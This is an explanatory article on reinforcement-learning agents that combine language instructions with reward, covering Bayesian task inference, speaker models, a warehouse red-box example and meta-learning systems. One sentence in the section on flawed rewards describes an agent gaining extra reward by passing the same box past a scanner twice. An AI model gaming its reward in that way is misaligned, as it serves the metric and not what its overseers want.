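# Combining language instructions with reward-based task inference in one agent

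## Why an agent might have both an instruction and a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a number that comes from its environment or from a grader. Many agents also receive an instruction, which says in ordinary language what they should do or avoid. A warehouse robot may be told to "deliver red boxes" and then earn a point for some deliveries and nothing for others. A language model working on a software problem gets a request at the start and a score at the end. The instruction and the reward both carry information about what the instructor wants. Designers have to decide how the agent should combine them and what it should do when they indicate different tasks. An early paper, *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice* (Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues,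 2004), describes simulated soccer players that received formally coded advice and could later unlearn it from reward. By 2019, the field was large enough for a review, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019).

### States, actions and an unknown reward function

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) describes. A state describes the situation at one moment, including where the robot stands, what it carries and which boxes are on the shelf. An action takes the agent to a next state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. The reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning means improving the policy.

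Later rewards count for less because a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The agent therefore tries to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … up to the horizon, the last step of the episode. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away is worth about 0.35 now.

A task here is a reward function. One function might reward red boxes and another blue ones, while the shelves, wheels and corridors stay the same. The agent usually cannot inspect the function and sees only the observed reward, which is the number it receives after each action. The observed reward may differ from the true reward, which expresses what the instructor wants.

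Beck and colleagues treat the unknown reward function as a hidden part of the state. The robot can see where it is but not which task it is in, and each reward it observes is evidence about the task. *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019) concludes that the best possible learner can act using only the current state and its belief, which is the probability it gives to each task based on everything observed so far. Computing that belief exactly is infeasible in all but the simplest problems, so practical systems approximate it. An instruction is also evidence about the hidden task, so it can be combined with the rewards, and the textbook method is Bayes' rule.

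### What each source lacks

Learning a task from reward alone is slow. Beck and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on a flat plane that has to reach a goal somewhere on a circle around its starting point. A standard algorithm that starts from scratch may need hundreds of thousands of interactions to learn one goal position, which a person could convey in a sentence. Reward also comes only after the agent has acted, which can be too late. *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a novice mushroom forager. An expert's warning about the deadly species prevents a fatal mistake, and a tip about where chanterelles grow narrows the search.

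The reward is often sparse as well. In *AgentRM* (2025), a language-model agent starts with a written task and receives a reward from its environment only at the final step, so one number covers all the good and bad moves in a long run. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) describes a related problem in training language models on instructions with several requirements. The untrained model seldom meets all of them, so the rewards are too rare or too alike to learn from. If a model met each of five requirements half the time, independently, it would satisfy the whole instruction in about one attempt out of 32.

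Reward can also be wrong, because people design reward functions. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Schoepp, Jafaripour et al., 2025) lists reliance on human-designed rewards among the field's main obstacles. If a designer rewards an agent for every box that passes a scanner, for example, the agent can get extra reward by passing the same box twice. But reward is tied to outcomes, so it reflects what happened when the box arrived, including things that nobody thought to mention beforehand.

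An instruction is quick and easy to give, but it applies in fewer situations than it seems to. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) models an instruction as a partial policy, which specifies an action for only some states. In the paper's setting, there are nine kinds of mushroom, and the learner meets patches of three. An instruction to take one particular kind applies in 28 of the 84 possible patches, and a listener who takes it literally picks at random in the other 56. A description of the reward, such as the value of spotted mushrooms, generalises much better. The 99 people in the experiment mostly gave instructions when they were advising on a single visible patch, and descriptions when the learner would go on to unseen ones.

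The words also need grounding, which means connecting them to the objects, states and actions of the environment. A robot can parse "red box" and still fail to identify which pixels are red. In *InstructRobot* (2025), a robot told to touch a red cube could not do so at first. It succeeded after changes to both what the agent observed and the reward, which now gave 1.0 for each finger on the correct cube and a penalty for touching the wrong ones. Because both changed together, the experiment does not show how much each contributed, but it does show an agent learning from reward what an instruction refers to. Luketina and colleagues called grounding a significant research challenge in 2019, and noted that a system without knowledge from outside its training tasks fails on a simple paraphrase, such as "grab a stick and come back" in place of "fetch a stick". Pretrained language models have made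 the paraphrase problem much smaller, but an agent still has to connect the word "stick" to an object in its environment.

Sumers and colleagues found direct evidence that the two sources together can do better than reward alone. They gave a reinforcement learner the utterances from their experiment and measured its regret, the reward it lost compared with making the best choices. After 25 actions, its regret was 12.14 without the utterances and between 9.42 and 10.23 with them, depending on how it interpreted them. We can't assume a gain of the same size for robots, because the task was easy, with single-step choices and word meanings the learner already knew.

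### Four roles for language

Language can play four roles in an agent that also has a reward. The choice of role largely determines whether the instruction or the reward takes priority when they conflict.

- **Prior over tasks.** The words change how probable each task is before the first reward comes in, and rewards then revise those probabilities. Colas and colleagues build a learner of this kind for video games. It holds many candidate sets of rules and uses a language model to estimate how likely a person who believed each set would be to write the advice it received. Reward can overrule the words here, given enough of it, unless the words have pushed the alternative's probability to zero.
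- **Shaping reward.** The words produce an extra reward whose purpose is to speed up learning, such as a small bonus when the robot moves towards a red box. Luketina and colleagues describe several systems that do this where the environment's own reward is sparse. The environment's reward remains the goal, and if the designer builds the bonus properly the words affect how fast the robot learns and leave its final behaviour alone.
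- **Definition of the objective.** The reward function itself comes from the words. In *Reward Generation via Large Vision-Language Model in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) the true reward is unobserved, and a model that handles images and text has to infer it from the instruction. *RDA* (2026) describes a system that splits an instruction into subtasks, writes reward code for them, trains policies on the code and revises it after examining how they behaved. The words cannot lose to the reward in such a system, since the reward is made out of them, but a bad translation goes unopposed for the same reason.
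- **Constraint.** The words set a limit that the agent must respect whatever reward it would gain by breaking it. "Avoid the scorpion" is the example in Luketina and colleagues. Reward decides everything that the limit leaves open.

The same sentence can serve in any of these roles. The wording of "Deliver red boxes" doesn't determine whether it is evidence about the task, a source of bonuses, the text from which someone generates the reward code, or a ban on touching boxes of any other colour.

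Surveys of language models in reinforcement learning tend to sort the work differently, by the component the model supplies. Schoepp and colleagues distinguish agent, planner and reward. *MIRA* (2026) summarises a scheme by Cao and colleagues with information processors, reward designers, decision-makers and generators. These labels are useful to an engineer, but they don't show how much authority the language has over the objective, since a "reward designer" may write a harmless bonus or the whole objective. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), for example, a programmer has already fixed the task reward, and a language model writes an additional reward from a user's stated preference. The user's words define part of the objective, because the user wants the agent to end up behaving differently, even though adding one reward to another looks like shaping.

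### The red-box example

To compare these roles, suppose a manager tells a warehouse robot to deliver red boxes. The task is either to deliver red boxes or to deliver blue ones, and the two are equally likely before the robot reads the instruction. Both colours are on the shelf, and the robot chooses one box per trip.

| | If the task is red | If the task is blue |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the instruction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
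| Relative chance that the manager says "deliver red boxes" | 9 | 1 |
| Chance of reward for delivering a red box | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance of reward for delivering a blue box | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The second row is a very simple speaker model, which gives the probability that a person who wants a given task will say a given instruction. Someone who wants red boxes is nine times as likely to say these words as someone who wants blue ones. The ratio is finite because people sometimes make mistakes, such as copying the wrong line from an order sheet. Each delivery earns a reward of 1 or 0, independently of the others once the task is fixed. The robot has all of these numbers.

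The reward is therefore noisy but not corrupted. Even when red is right, a red box earns nothing in one delivery out of five, so a single unrewarded red box is not a sign of a fault. The reward channel would be faulty if its actual rates differed from those in the table, for instance because a scanner had begun to confuse the colours.

### Why the words and the reward may disagree

Suppose the robot delivers red boxes all morning and earns almost nothing, but gets a reward for nearly every one of the few blue boxes it tries. Four quite different things could explain this.

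The manager may have misspoken or been vague. *A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments* (Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi, 2024) points out that people who guide learning agents are not uniformly reliable. If the manager said "red" but meant "blue", the rewards can reveal the mistake, and the robot should gradually abandon the instruction as they accumulate. If the manager said "red boxes" and meant boxes with a red label, the robot should keep the instruction and use the rewards to choose between the possible meanings.

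The robot may have misread a good instruction. Its camera might confuse colours under warehouse lighting, or it might take an order about one shipment for a standing rule. Sumers and colleagues tested a version of the second error. Learners that assumed the speaker was thinking a fixed distance ahead recovered the speaker's preferences less well than a learner that inferred the distance from the utterance (average future rewards of 0.83 and 0.91, against 0.94). When the robot has misread an instruction, it should correct its interpretation and keep the task unchanged. This correction also affects more than a change of task would, because a robot that is wrong about "red" will misread every later order that contains the word.

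The task may have changed. The customer wanted red boxes at eight o'clock and blue ones at ten. The manager's instruction and the early rewards were correct when they were given, but both are now out of date. The usual formal treatment works badly here because it assumes that the hidden task stays the same throughout a trial, so it weights a reward from eight o'clock as heavily as one from noon. The robot should discount old instructions and rewards and look for a newer instruction.

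The reward may instead be faulty. For example, the manager may want red boxes while the scanner rewards the robot for blue ones. The robot should then keep following the instruction, report the scanner's fault, and give little weight to further rewards from it, however many there are.

The robot may be unable to tell these explanations apart from the rewards alone. In the extreme cases, the manager meant blue, the camera swaps the two colours, the order changed just before the first delivery, or the scanner swaps the two colours. In all four cases, the boxes that the robot labels blue earn a reward with probability 0.8 and the boxes it labels red with probability 0.2. But the robot should switch to the boxes it labels blue in the first three cases, and keep delivering the ones it labels red if the scanner is wrong. More deliveries past the same scanner will not show which explanation is right,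 so the robot has to rely on how probable each one was to begin with, or on other information, such as a second count of the boxes or the manager's answer to a question.

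## Treating the instruction as a prior and updating it with reward

With Bayes' rule, an agent can work out how probable each task is after it has read an instruction and collected some experience. Write T for the task, L for the language the agent received, and E for its experience, meaning the actions it took and what followed them, rewards included. Then

P(T | E, L) = P(E, L | T) P(T) / P(E, L).

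The denominator is the same for every task. It only scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, so we can drop it and write ∝, "is proportional to". The term P(E, L | T) splits into P(L | T) P(E | L, T). If the experience does not depend on the words once the task is fixed, then P(E | L, T) is just P(E | T), and the rule becomes

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) P(L | T) P(T).

Colas and colleagues use this formula for their video-game learner, where T is a complete set of game rules. P(T) is the probability of the task before the agent reads the instruction. P(L | T) is the speaker model, and P(E | T) measures how well the task predicts the agent's experience. Multiplying P(T) by P(L | T) and rescaling gives the task prior, the agent's belief after reading the instruction and before its first reward. Multiplying the task prior by P(E | T) and rescaling again gives the task posterior.

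### The first two deliveries

In the red-box example, the odds of red to blue start at 1 to 1, and the instruction raises them to 9 to 1, a 0.90 probability that the task is red. The robot then delivers a red box and receives no reward. This outcome is four times as likely if the task is blue, so the odds fall to 9 to 4. A second unrewarded red box lowers them to 9 to 16.

| | Odds of red to blue | Probability that the task is red | Expected reward from a red box next | Expected reward from a blue box next |
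|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the instruction | 9 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| After one unrewarded red box | 2.25 to 1 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| After two unrewarded red boxes | 0.56 to 1 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

If 1,000 managers gave this instruction, 900 would want red boxes and 100 would want blue. Two red deliveries in a row would go unrewarded for 36 of the 900 and 64 of the 100. So of the 100 cases in which the robot sees two failures, the manager wanted red in 36.

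A robot that picks the box with the higher expected reward still follows the instruction after one failure and switches to blue after two. Even then, the instruction keeps the probability of red above the 0.06 that the same two failures would have produced without it.

### When the words and the experience are not independent

The robot delivers red boxes because the manager told it to, so its experience depends on the instruction, but this doesn't invalidate the formula. The robot chooses a box based on the instruction and its earlier rewards, and it can't see the hidden task. The probability of its choice is therefore the same whether the task is red or blue, and it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. The formula only requires that nothing besides the task and the box affects both the reward for a delivery and the wording of the instruction.

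That condition fails if the manager and the person who set up the scanner both copied the colour from the same order sheet. An error on the sheet would make both the instruction and the rewards wrong, and the robot would count one source as two. The condition also fails if a language model grades each delivery by comparing it with the manager's instruction. The rewards would then repeat the instruction, so the robot would grow more confident without learning anything new about what the manager wants.

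Language can also be feedback on what the learner has done. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) studied 104 pairs of people playing a game in which one player, the learner, steered a robot to collect coloured shapes. The other player could see what each shape was worth and sent messages after every round. These included evaluations such as "good job" in about 63% of rounds, descriptions of what was valuable in 34%, and statements of what the learner should have done in only 6%. A listener can use "good job" as evidence about the task only if they know what the learner has just done.

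Bayes' rule still applies when someone comments on the agent's behaviour, but the speaker model has to change from P(L | T) to P(L | E, T), the probability of the message given both the task and the behaviour it comments on. The artificial learners in the same work do roughly this. They attach praise to the features of the path the robot has just taken, and a remark about blue squares to blue squares. A Bayesian regression then updates the estimated value of each feature.

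### What a speaker model assumes about the speaker

The mushroom study by Sumers and colleagues builds its speaker model on the Rational Speech Acts framework, a theory of how listeners infer more than words literally mean. The framework starts with an imaginary literal listener, who understands only the literal meaning. A speaker who knows the true state w chooses the utterance u with a probability proportional to exp(β U(u, w)), where U is how useful the utterance would be to the literal listener and β is how consistently the speaker picks the most useful one. A pragmatic listener then infers the state from the utterance: P(w | u) ∝ P(u | w) P(w). If Alice says that she ate some of the cookies, the pragmatic listener infers that she left a few, because "all" would have been more informative had it been true.

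The standard theory measures an utterance's usefulness by how much the listener learns. Sumers and colleagues instead measured it by how much reward the listener earns from the present choice and later ones. Their participants did not quite follow this model, which predicts that a helpful speaker will exaggerate when that leads to better choices. They often chose a true statement that would earn the listener less.

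The robot's behaviour depends heavily on β, the assumed carefulness of managers, even when the instruction and rewards are the same. Suppose that naming the right colour has a usefulness of 1 to the warehouse robot and naming the wrong colour has a usefulness of 0. The instruction then favours red by exp(β) to 1, so the ratio of 9 to 1 corresponds to a β of about 2.2. With β = 1, the prior probability of red would be 0.73, and the robot would switch to blue after a single failure. With β = 3, it would be 0.95, and the robot would still favour red after two failures.

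*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) shows that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of a person can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. This worst case may be unusual, however. The paper also identifies conditions under which the reward error grows at most in proportion to the model error, and in its experiments the inferred rewards consistently improved as the assumed model came closer to real behaviour.

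A wrong speaker model does the most damage when the words and the other evidence conflict. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. Inference from her words assigns high probability to a preference for toast, while inference from her choices assigns high probability to a preference for cake, so at least one of them uses a wrong model of Alice. If the agent multiplies the two likelihoods, every candidate preference gets a very low score from one source or the other, and the rescaled result may be meaningless.

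Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose that the agent should become less certain when its sources of evidence conflict. If Alice asks for the shortest flight but has usually bought cheap ones, their agent would keep some probability on every trade-off between price and time, including those that favour flights of medium price and length. However, broader beliefs give the agent less guidance on what to do now. They tested the idea only in a toy environment, but the problem they describe affects any system that multiplies evidence from words and rewards.

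Some systems do not model how people choose their words. In *QuickLAP* (2025), which combines spoken and physical corrections, one language model identifies which task features an utterance refers to, and another estimates how their values should change. The learner then treats this estimate as a noisy measurement of the person's preferences. This simplifies the mathematics, but any error in translating the utterance also enters the update as data.

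### Inferring the rules of a video game from advice and play

Colas and colleagues' learner shows what applying the full formula requires in a richer setting than two colours of box. Its ten games look like grids of coloured squares, and the player has to find out what each colour does.

Each hypothesis is a short program in the Video Game Description Language. It specifies how objects of each colour behave, what happens when two colours collide, which collisions earn or lose a point, and how the player wins or loses. Simpler programs start out more probable. Under the prior, each pair of objects has a 25% chance of interacting, and the death of any object has a 10% chance of contributing to a win or a loss.

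The learner scores a piece of advice by describing one of these programs to a language model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, and prompting it to write a message for a future player. The score P(L | T) is the probability that the language model gives to the exact message the learner received. The message "avoid yellow at all cost!" scores higher under a program in which yellow objects kill the player. Colas and colleagues acknowledge that this is not an accurate model of how people write, but argue that only the differences between programs affect the posterior. Those differences can be too large because the probabilities of the words multiply. If each of 50 words is 10% more probable under one program than another, the whole message is 117 times more probable under that program.

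The learner uses simulation to estimate how likely its experience is under a program that describes a hypothetical game. It breaks its play into events, such as an object moving, disappearing or yielding a reward. For each event, it runs the hypothetical game 20 times from the state just before, taking the same action it took in play, and counts how often the event occurs. If the event occurs in 14 of the 20 runs, it gets a likelihood of 0.7 under that program. The learner then multiplies the likelihoods of all the events, assuming that events are independent given the program.

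A game with five objects has more than 10²⁰ possible programs, far too many to score. The learner therefore uses a particle filter, which approximates the full distribution with a sample of 20 programs. In each round of inference, it resamples them, which tends to duplicate probable programs and drop improbable ones, and then tries five times to change one rule in each. It always accepts a change that makes the program more probable, and accepts one that halves the probability half the time. It runs one round every 20 steps of the game, and 20 rounds whenever the player dies or a new kind of object appears. Using 10 programs was faster, but the learner sometimes failed to find a good one quickly enough for the player to survive.

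The advice also influences which changes the learner tries. The language model answers multiple-choice questions about the message, such as what happens to the player when it touches yellow. The learner averages these answers with its ordinary way of proposing rules, so it tries the rules in the message early. Colas and colleagues' rule for accepting changes doesn't correct for this bias, as a textbook sampler would, so the advice may carry more weight than the formula assigns to it.

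The learner plans with the single most probable program. It gives each collision it could cause a value for winning, from 0 up to 10 for a collision that helps to win the game. It adds a value for learning, the share of the 20 programs that disagree with the most common prediction about that collision. It then samples a goal with probability proportional to the total and searches for a sequence of ten actions that reaches it. Before acting, it simulates a few steps ahead ten times to check for an unexpected death.

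### How much the advice helped

Colas and colleagues recruited 122 people and analyzed data from 120, with 40 in each of three conditions. The first group learned only from playing, the second also received a message from an earlier human player, and the third also received a message written by the model. Each person played five of the ten games and had 15 lives to finish the four levels of each game. The model played every game 20 times per condition and received the same messages as the people.

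The researchers measured learning by the normalised area under the learning curve, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a player completes more levels with fewer lives.

| Learner | Median attempts needed without advice | Median attempts needed with human advice | Gain in score from human advice | Gain in score from model advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 2.25 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Model | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.04 | 0.088 |

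All four gains were statistically significant. The advice helped most where there was a hidden mechanism or a danger to describe. In four of the games, players who received a warning died 37% to 67% less often than players who did not. The advice helped people least in games that depended on quick reactions.

People did about equally well with either kind of message, but the model learned significantly more from its own. Human players often wrote things it could not use, such as general strategies ("take time to look for safe patterns") and comparisons ("orange is like terminator"). The model's messages came from the same language model it used to interpret them, so its speaker model fitted them much better. The gain of 0.04 is therefore the better guide to how such a system would do with instructions from people.

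In an ablation, the researchers removed the language-guided proposals to measure their contribution. The score fell by 0.058, which left it 0.030 above learning from experience alone. So about two-thirds of the 0.088 gain from model-written advice came from suggesting which rules to try, and about one-third from using the advice as evidence for or against them. With 10²⁰ possible programs, finding a good candidate is harder than recognising one. The warehouse robot has only two tasks to consider, so it would gain nothing from suggestions about which to try.

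Colas and colleagues also had LLaMA-3.1-70B play the games on its own. It never completed more than one level of any game from experience alone, and it did not learn significantly better with advice. The model dates from 2024, so this is weak evidence about how newer models would do without the Bayesian method.

### When the advice is false

About 11% of the human messages contained errors. In a game called *avoidGeorge*, one message wrongly warned that green blocks were dangerous. The person who received it and the model both never touched green blocks in the first three episodes, while other players touched them five times on average. One message can't show how often this happens, but the way the model plans suggests why it happened here. If all 20 programs include the rule that green kills, they all make the same prediction about touching green, so the learning value of touching it is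 zero and the agent has no reason to collect the one observation that would correct the mistake.

Accurate advice can also narrow the search. In another experiment, each agent played for two lives and then wrote a message for the next agent. In *plaqueAttack*, which has two workable strategies, the messages could describe only one, and performance sometimes dropped in later generations because the agents did not explore the other.

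Colas and colleagues conclude that their model cannot judge how reliable advice is or adjust its exploration accordingly. Their speaker model has no term for a person who is mistaken about the game. They note that people check what others tell them against what they already believe, although developmental psychologists have found that teaching can restrict exploration in people too.

The simplest repair is to add one. Let ε be the probability that the speaker is mistaken, in which case the message has nothing to do with the true task. The likelihood of the message then becomes

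P(L | T) = (1 − ε) P(L | T, speaker informed) + ε P(L | speaker mistaken).

The last term is the same for every task, so it limits how far a single message can shift the odds. The warehouse robot's numbers fit this form if the manager names the right colour four times out of five and otherwise picks one of the two at random. "Deliver red boxes" then has a probability of 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 when the task is red and 0.1 when it is blue. The agent can also treat ε as unknown and revise its estimate as rewards come in, which would let it learn that a particular adviser is often wrong.

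### Language models that hold the beliefs themselves

Colas and colleagues use a language model to supply some of the probabilities and ordinary code to update the agent's beliefs. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, use language models for the updating too. They start from posterior sampling for reinforcement learning, an established algorithm. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs. It acts for the whole episode as if that hypothesis were true, then updates its beliefs based on what happened.

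After one unrewarded red box, a warehouse robot using posterior sampling would deliver a red box on the next trip with probability 0.69 and a blue one with probability 0.31. The robot in the table above, which always picks the box that seems better, would certainly deliver a red one. Posterior sampling occasionally tries unlikely tasks, and does so less often as evidence against them builds up. Sumers and colleagues used the same technique, also called Thompson sampling, in their mushroom study, starting from the listener's beliefs after hearing an utterance.

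Arumugam and Griffiths use language models in three roles. The first writes down a plausible hypothesis about the environment, based on the agent's current beliefs. The second chooses the actions that would be best if that hypothesis were true. The third rewrites the beliefs at the end of the episode, using the actions taken and the rewards received. The beliefs are a text describing what the agent knows and how uncertain it is about the rest. Arumugam and Griffiths call this text a posterior for convenience, but point out that it differs from a posterior in the statistical sense. A later paper, *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026), describes it as a compromise that gives up statistical rigour to make the problem tractable.

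The text works better as a posterior on some tasks than on others. In a game with five options, one of which paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%, the GPT-4o agent kept correct counts of successes and failures but was worse at drawing hypotheses at random. At a sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's output is) of 1 or below, it tended to favour whichever option had paid out most so far. At 1.2, it lost less reward over 100 rounds than the classical algorithm, but there were only 20 trials. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) also reports that sampling through language can be unstable when rewards are noisy or there are many options.

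The agent did best in puzzles with clear feedback. It had eight attempts to find a three-digit code among 720 possibilities, and six attempts to guess a five-letter word in a version of Wordle. In both, it explored more effectively than three other language-model agent designs. None of its prompts told it to explore, so the exploration came from the algorithm. In a small navigation task where actions had random effects, the agent made planning errors and failed when it used GPT-4o. With the stronger o1-mini, it matched the classical algorithm, but the planning errors returned when Arumugam and Griffiths made the task larger.

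Posterior sampling also has a limitation that better language models would not remove. The agent always acts as if some hypothesis were true, so it never takes an action whose only use is to provide information. Liu and colleagues give the example of a mail robot that tries one office after another without ever reading the building's directory. Information-directed sampling addresses this by accepting some loss of reward in return for information. In a preliminary test on a version of Wordle with numbers, Arumugam and Griffiths found that it came closer to the best possible strategy.

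*Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) applies this idea to robots. The robot samples a wording of the instruction, acts on it, and uses a vision-language model to revise the set of wordings after seeing the result. The robot is uncertain about which wording will produce the right behaviour from its control policy, while the task itself stays fixed.

### Tasks that the prior leaves out

Arumugam and Griffiths make the standard assumption that the prior is well specified, meaning that it gives the true environment a probability above zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability by the likelihood, so a task that starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence. If the prior is inaccurate but doesn't rule out the true task, the agent earns less reward for a while, but further evidence can correct the error.

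Their customer-service experiment shows how easily the assumption fails when the prior comes from language. A customer describes a technical problem, and the agent has 20 turns to ask questions or suggest solutions. It receives a reward when a solution works. GPT-4o read the complaint and wrote the prior, a list of possible causes with a probability for each. Sometimes the list omitted the true cause. The agent still often succeeded, and none of the competing designs did significantly better. Arumugam and Griffiths then added the true cause to the list and let GPT-4o assign its probability without telling it that this cause was correct. The agent then far outperformed the others. Nobody can make this correction in practice, because it requires already knowing the true cause.

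The warehouse robot has the same weakness. Suppose the manager needs green boxes, which the robot has never considered, and the robot delivers ten red boxes and ten blue ones without any reward. Each unrewarded red box divides the odds of red by four and each unrewarded blue box multiplies them by four, so the robot ends where it began, 90% sure that the task is red. Yet these 20 failures have a probability of about one in 90 million under either task. Rescaling hides this because it compares the tasks only with each other. The robot could detect the problem by checking, before it rescales, whether any task on its list makes the evidence reasonably likely. If none does, it should look for a task missing from the list or a fault in the scanner.

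## Agents trained to combine instructions and reward without explicit Bayesian inference

An agent can also learn to weigh an instruction against its rewards without being given a speaker model or probabilities to multiply. The usual method is meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network on many tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly.

In the version closest to Bayesian inference, the network updates a memory at every step from the current state, its last action and its last reward. For each trial, the designer draws a task at random and lets the network act in it for the whole trial. A training algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, to raise the total reward over all the trials. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the memory changes, so the agent has to hold whatever it learns about a new task in its memory.

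Two trials that have looked identical so far may belong to different tasks, and the network can't treat them differently. The best it can do is choose the action with the highest average return over those tasks, weighted by how often each task produces that history in training. Those weightings are the task posterior. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Markovian*, write the objective as

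E[ Σₜ E over M ~ p(M | hₜ) of r_M(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where hₜ is everything the agent has observed up to step t, M is a candidate task and r_M is its reward function. The network doesn't have to compute p(M | hₜ) explicitly. It only has to tell apart the histories that call for different actions. For the red-box robot, a memory of one number would be enough: the deliveries that pointed to red (rewarded red boxes and unrewarded blue ones) minus those that pointed to blue.

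Ordinary reinforcement learning on a single fixed task doesn't reward the network for developing such a memory. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with four equally likely answers, one of which earns a reward of 1. A policy that ignores its past rewards earns 1/4 on average, while one that tries the answers in turn and rules out those that earn nothing always reaches the right one.

### Where the instruction enters the network

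The simplest design turns the instruction into a vector, called an embedding, and feeds it to the network with the state at every step. The training loss is still the negative of the total reward. Because the loss has no term for obeying the instruction, the network learns to use the instruction only as far as it helps earn reward in the training tasks.

In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Language Instructions* (2022), Bing, Koch and colleagues presented an early system that combined instructions with reward. The instruction shaped how the agent interpreted the task, and the agent then learned to solve it by trial and error. The researchers tested the system on Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, and reported significantly higher success rates than the best earlier methods in both training and testing.

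In Meta-World, language and rewards can provide different information about a task. According to the Farama Foundation's *Benchmark Descriptions*, the agent in the simplest meta-learning test cannot observe the goal's position and has to find it by trial and error. It could learn which skill to use from a sentence such as "push the puck to the goal", and would learn where the goal is from the rewards. Good results in such a setting would show that words and rewards can complement each other, but not how the agent would behave if the sentence named the wrong skill.

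### Correcting an ambiguous instruction

In the earlier paper *Guiding Policies with Language via Meta-Learning* (2018), Co-Reyes, Gupta and colleagues used further language instead of rewards at test time. In their main environment, a building with six rooms, the agent receives an instruction such as "Move green triangle to green square". It can't see through closed doors, so it can't tell from the instruction where to go. After each attempt, a program compares what the agent did with a list of five subgoals and returns the first one the agent missed, such as "enter the blue room".

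One part of the network embeds the instruction. Another embeds each past attempt together with the correction that followed it, and averages the results. The policy receives both embeddings and the current state. The method uses reward only during training. For each training task, the researchers first used reinforcement learning to train an expert on the true reward. They then let the network act, had the expert label every state the network visited with a near-optimal action, and trained the network to predict those labels.

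On new tasks, the agent completed 7% of the subgoals with the instruction alone, 46% after one correction and 82% after five. A network that received all five subgoals at the start completed 73%. A learner that used only reward eventually did better, but needed more than 1,000 attempts per task to reach a similar level.

Co-Reyes and colleagues also tried replacing each correction with the total reward for the attempt. This version did poorly in the building but reasonably well in a second environment, where a robot pushed blocks towards a target. A single number probably provides too little of the information the agent needs in the building. Simple yes-or-no messages there, such as "you are in the wrong room", raised completion only to 9% after five corrections.

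Removing the instruction reduced completion after five corrections only from 82% to 79%. The corrections repeated most of what the instruction contained and never contradicted it, so training did not determine which the agent should follow if they conflicted. Averaging the corrections would also cause trouble if a user changed their mind, because an average does not depend on the order of the corrections.

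### Later systems that let the instruction replace reward

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 go further and use the instruction in place of the rewards that would otherwise identify the task. Singla, Natarajan and Diddigi (2026), in *From Trajectories to Instructions*, start from model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a method that learns starting weights θ from which a network can adapt quickly. In the standard method, the agent makes some attempts at the new task, computes a loss L from its rewards and takes a step of size α to reduce that loss:

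θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ).

Their version, LA-MAML, computes the change from the instruction instead:

θ′ = θ + δ f(instruction),

where δ is a step size and f is a learned function from an embedding of the sentence to changes in the weights. Reward still trains θ and f, because the loss is the negative return of the adapted policy, summed over the training tasks. But once the agent has read the instruction for a new task, no reward can change its weights.

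Singla and colleagues tested this in BabyAI, a grid world with instructions about coloured objects and doors. On unseen tasks, LA-MAML needed fewer steps on average than the alternatives in all seven environments, although its lead over MAML was negligible in one (43.6 steps against 44.2). In a door-opening environment, it averaged 204 steps, compared with 561 for MAML and 463 for a policy that read the instruction but used no meta-learning. BabyAI gives a reward only for finishing the task, so part of MAML's disadvantage may come from failed attempts, which gave it no reward to adapt to.

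Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-Decision Agent*, use text instead of reward to identify the task at test time. They first train an encoder to summarise recorded states, actions and rewards as an embedding of the task. They then train a text encoder on batches of recordings and descriptions, so that each description's embedding lies close to that of its own recording and far from the others. At test time, the agent uses the text embedding instead of inferring one from experience. This training assumes that a description and its recording always belong to the same task, so a wrong description would push the text encoder to learn a false match. Zhang, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Transformers As Zero-Shot Learners via Text-Behavior Alignment*, also explore text descriptions for tasks that people cannot easily demonstrate.

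LaMer, a recent method from the Brbic Lab at EPFL, trains language-model agents to maximise their total reward over several episodes. Between episodes, the agent adapts to its experience by writing a reflection on what happened and using it to change its strategy, without changing its weights. After three attempts, LaMer agents succeeded more often than agents that relied on prompting or ordinary reinforcement learning.

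### Learned trust reflects the training tasks

How much weight a trained network gives an instruction depends on how often instructions were right in its training tasks. Suppose a designer trains the warehouse robot on trials of ten deliveries, with the same reward rates as before (0.8 for the right colour and 0.2 for the wrong one). In one training set the manager always names the right colour, while in the other the manager names the wrong colour in a random 20% of trials.

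A robot told to deliver red boxes could always deliver red. Or it could start with odds of 4 to 1 that the instruction is right, update them after each delivery and choose the more probable colour, following the instruction if the odds are even. One unrewarded red box would lower the odds to 1 to 1, and a second would lower them to 1 to 4, so this robot would switch to blue if its first two deliveries went unrewarded.

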